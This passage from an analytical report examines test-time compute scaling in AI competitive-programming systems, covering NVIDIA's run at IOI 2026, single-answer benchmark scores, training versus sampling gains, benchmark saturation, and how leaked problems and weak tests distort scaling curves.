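The agent had solved three problems after one hour, four after three hours and five after seven, which is close to a log-linear trend. However, the trend rests on one run and five problems, and hours do not measure compute. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described the system as a model with a small harness for scaling test-time compute, but The Decoder does not report how much compute it used. The agent also learned whether each submission had passed, so later attempts may have benefited from that feedback as well as from the extra time.

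### NVIDIA's run at IOI 2026

Ficek and colleagues ran their system during the IOI in August 2026, before the problems became public. It kept to the contestants' limits on time and submissions, including at most one submission a minute. It could run code locally but could not use the internet. NVIDIA was not an official contestant and the IOI did not supervise the run, so the score is not in the official rankings. People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that Xu Qiwen of China was the human champion among nearly 400 contestants.

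The team made three main changes to the system they had tested on the 2025 problems.

Training Ultra-CC on reasoning traces from GLM-5.2 instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised its single-answer score on the 2025 problems from 50.7% to 59.4% and shortened its average output from about 90,000 to 84,000 tokens.

**A faster but weaker model.** They stored the model's weights at lower precision and had it predict several tokens at a time. Each GPU then produced 3.7 times as many tokens per second, but the single-answer score fell from 59.4% to 52.8%. If all the extra speed went into writing more programs, the trade was worthwhile as long as each doubling of programs added more than

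6.6 / log₂(3.7) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The earlier Ultra-CC's score rose from 304 points with one attempt to 505 with 200, an average gain of 4.4 percentage points each time the number of attempts doubled. The trade therefore looks slightly favorable, although the gain per doubling probably shrinks as attempts increase.

The first four rounds of GenCorrect were unchanged, but in the fifth and last round the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200, because the gains had shrunk over successive rounds and the team expected little from another 200. The system ran the programs on 100 generated inputs, ranked them with a scoring script that the model had written from the subtask rules, and submitted the top ten.

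The plan allowed for a total of 10,800 programs across the six problems. At 84,000 tokens each, they would use about 0.9 billion tokens, roughly a sixteenth of what GenCluster used on the 2025 problems, though Ultra-CC needs much more computation per token.

Ficek and colleagues give only the total score of 535.4, so it is unclear on which subtasks the system lost the other 64.6 points. After the contest, they ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72 points, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest-scoring run would have finished just behind Xu. Even the highest-scoring run lost 54 points, which suggests that the system could not solve some subtasks, but confirming this would require the score for each subtask.

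### Why a contest win cannot establish a scaling law

Measuring a scaling law requires testing the same system with at least two reasoning budgets, and a contest normally tests only one. Comparing contests from different years does not help, because the model changes too. OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile at the 2024 IOI and the 98th in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that the later system used general models instead of one trained for the IOI, so the rise cannot be attributed to more reasoning.

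The IOI 2026 results come closest to comparing two budgets. The live run allowed 1,800 programs per problem and the standard version 1,000, a difference of 0.85 doublings. The live run scored 13.68 points more than the average of the five standard runs, or about 16 points per doubling, but this could easily be noise. The range of the standard runs implies a standard deviation of about 22 points, so a single run would often land 14 points above their average. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 40 runs of each version. The live run also chose its last ten submissions differently, so even 40 runs would not isolate the effect of writing more programs.

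Even a perfect score on a small contest leaves a lot of uncertainty about a system's true solve rate. A system with a 78% chance of solving each problem would solve all 12 ICPC problems about one time in 20, and one with a 55% chance would solve all five AtCoder problems about as often.

### Single-answer scores

Scores for one answer per problem track progress better because researchers can repeat the test many times. Ficek and colleagues tested ten models on the IOI 2025 and ICPC 2025 problems and on LiveCodeBench Pro, an olympiad-level benchmark from June 2025. They averaged the contest scores over 1,000 runs and the benchmark scores over eight.

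| Model | LiveCodeBench Pro pass@1 | ICPC 2025 pass@1 | IOI 2025 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, before contest training | 17.6% | 16.9% | 21.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.4% | 45.8% | 40.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | 71.6% | 51.0% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | 74.5% | 57.4% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.5% | 65.8% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.2% | 69.6% | 56.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.8% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

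From GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025) to GLM-5.2 (2026), scores rose by 25 points on the IOI, 20 on the ICPC and 17 on LiveCodeBench Pro. As a rougher comparison, the best model in *Humanity's Last Code Exam* solved 25% of older World Finals problems in mid-2025 with one answer per problem, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 70% of the 2025 problems.

Longer traces do not account for all of this progress. On the IOI problems, GLM-5.2 scored nearly 11 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash while using fewer tokens on average (86,000 versus 120,000). The comparison between o3-mini and o4-mini a year earlier also showed that a better model can need less reasoning.

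The table also shows how much a contest system adds to its model. Ultra-CC solves about 6.9 of the 12 ICPC problems on average with a single answer per problem, compared with 9.6 after two rounds of GenCorrect.

### How much came from training

For the small model, Nano-CC, the same paper breaks down the improvement on the IOI 2025 problems by stage.

| Stage | Score out of 600 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
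| Starting model, one answer | 130 | – |
| After supervised training | 280 | +150 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | +11 |
| With five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 | +177 |

Test-time compute therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement, and nearly all the rest came from supervised training on 1.2 million reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

This breakdown can depend on the order of the stages, since GenCorrect might have helped the untrained starting model less. The paper doesn't test this, but it does report that model's score with 200 independent attempts per problem and unlimited submissions.

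| | One attempt | 200 attempts | Gain from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 130 | 272 | +142 |
| After training | 291 | 461 | +170 |
| **Gain from training** | **+161** | **+189** | |

Training and sampling each add about 140 to 190 points, with little difference depending on which is counted first, and each adds slightly more when combined with the other. A single answer from the trained model scored higher than the best of 200 from the original. Each doubling of the number of samples added about 19 points to the original model's score. At that rate, the original would have needed about 400 attempts per problem to match one from the trained model, and more if the gain per doubling shrank.

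Reinforcement learning looks unimportant in this breakdown, but Ficek and colleagues chose a version of the model from only step 39 of that training. They suggest that one reward at the end of a trace of up to 255,000 tokens gives the model little guidance about which parts were useful. When reinforcement learning started from the untrained model, 30 steps added only about 3 percentage points. DeepSeek's models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so Nano-CC may have gained some of its benefit by imitating their traces.

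Some of the gain from training may come from greater test-time compute, since imitating DeepSeek's long traces may have taught Nano-CC to write longer ones. The paper reports average lengths for Ultra-CC but not for Nano before and after training, so it does not show how large any such effect was.

### Scores close to the maximum

As scores approach 100%, a benchmark stops showing whether extra compute helps. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score that seems possible. By this definition, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it studied were saturated. The paper calls a benchmark stagnant when the top scores are close together but well below that limit, in which case better models may later have distinguishable scores again.

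The IOI leaderboard from Vals AI looks saturated. On October 29, 2026, its top five models scored between 91.17% and 100%. With 18 problems, the formula that Akhtar and colleagues use gives a standard error of about 14 points for the difference between first and fifth place, so the nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. The formula is deliberately cautious, but an ordinary binomial calculation still gives a standard error of nearly 7 points.

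Models with the same score can still differ in cost. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100%, at $5.31 and $6.50 per test respectively, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.89% at $1.26 per test. Once models score 100%, any further improvement will appear as lower costs or shorter times rather than higher scores.

The open models that Ficek and colleagues tested still have room to improve their single-answer scores on the 2025 contests. GLM-5.2 could gain another 34 points on both the IOI and the ICPC.

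### Leaked problems and weak tests

Live contests largely rule out memorized solutions because the problems are new, but later tests on the same problems do not. Ficek and colleagues removed the IOI 2025, ICPC 2025 and LiveCodeBench Pro problems from their own training data but could not do so for other developers' models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 came out after the 2025 contests and may have been trained on published solutions.

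When testing o1 on Codeforces problems, OpenAI used only contests held after the cutoff for the model's training data, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. The team also searched for test problems that the model might already have seen, comparing texts by meaning rather than exact wording.

The IOI 2026 results also suggest that memorized solutions did not greatly inflate Ultra-CC's 2025 score. With the standard version of GenCorrect, Ultra-CC averaged 502.0 points on the 2025 problems and 521.72 on the 2026 problems, whereas its score should have fallen if memorization had helped much in 2025. The gold threshold fell from 438.3 to 361.12, which suggests that the 2026 problems were harder for people. Better training data for the 2026 model could have hidden a small drop, but probably not a large one.

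Weak tests cause the opposite error, in which a wrong program counts as correct. Li and colleagues measured this by generating tests for 50 Codeforces problems and submitting programs that passed them to Codeforces. When the programs had passed only the basic tests, Codeforces accepted 42 of the 50, so 16% of the apparent successes were failures. After they added tests designed to expose differences between programs, Codeforces accepted 48. Other researchers built CodeContests+, the benchmark *ARIADNE* (2026) uses, by replacing the tests in the older CodeContests so that fewer wrong programs would pass.

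The two errors distort scaling curves differently. A model that remembers a leaked solution needs little reasoning and few attempts, so leaks raise scores most at small budgets and make the curve look too flat. Weak tests matter more at large budgets. If a model cannot solve a problem but 1% of its wrong programs pass the tests, its pass@1 on that problem would be 1% and its pass@200 would be 87%. A researcher could mistake this increase for strong test-time scaling.
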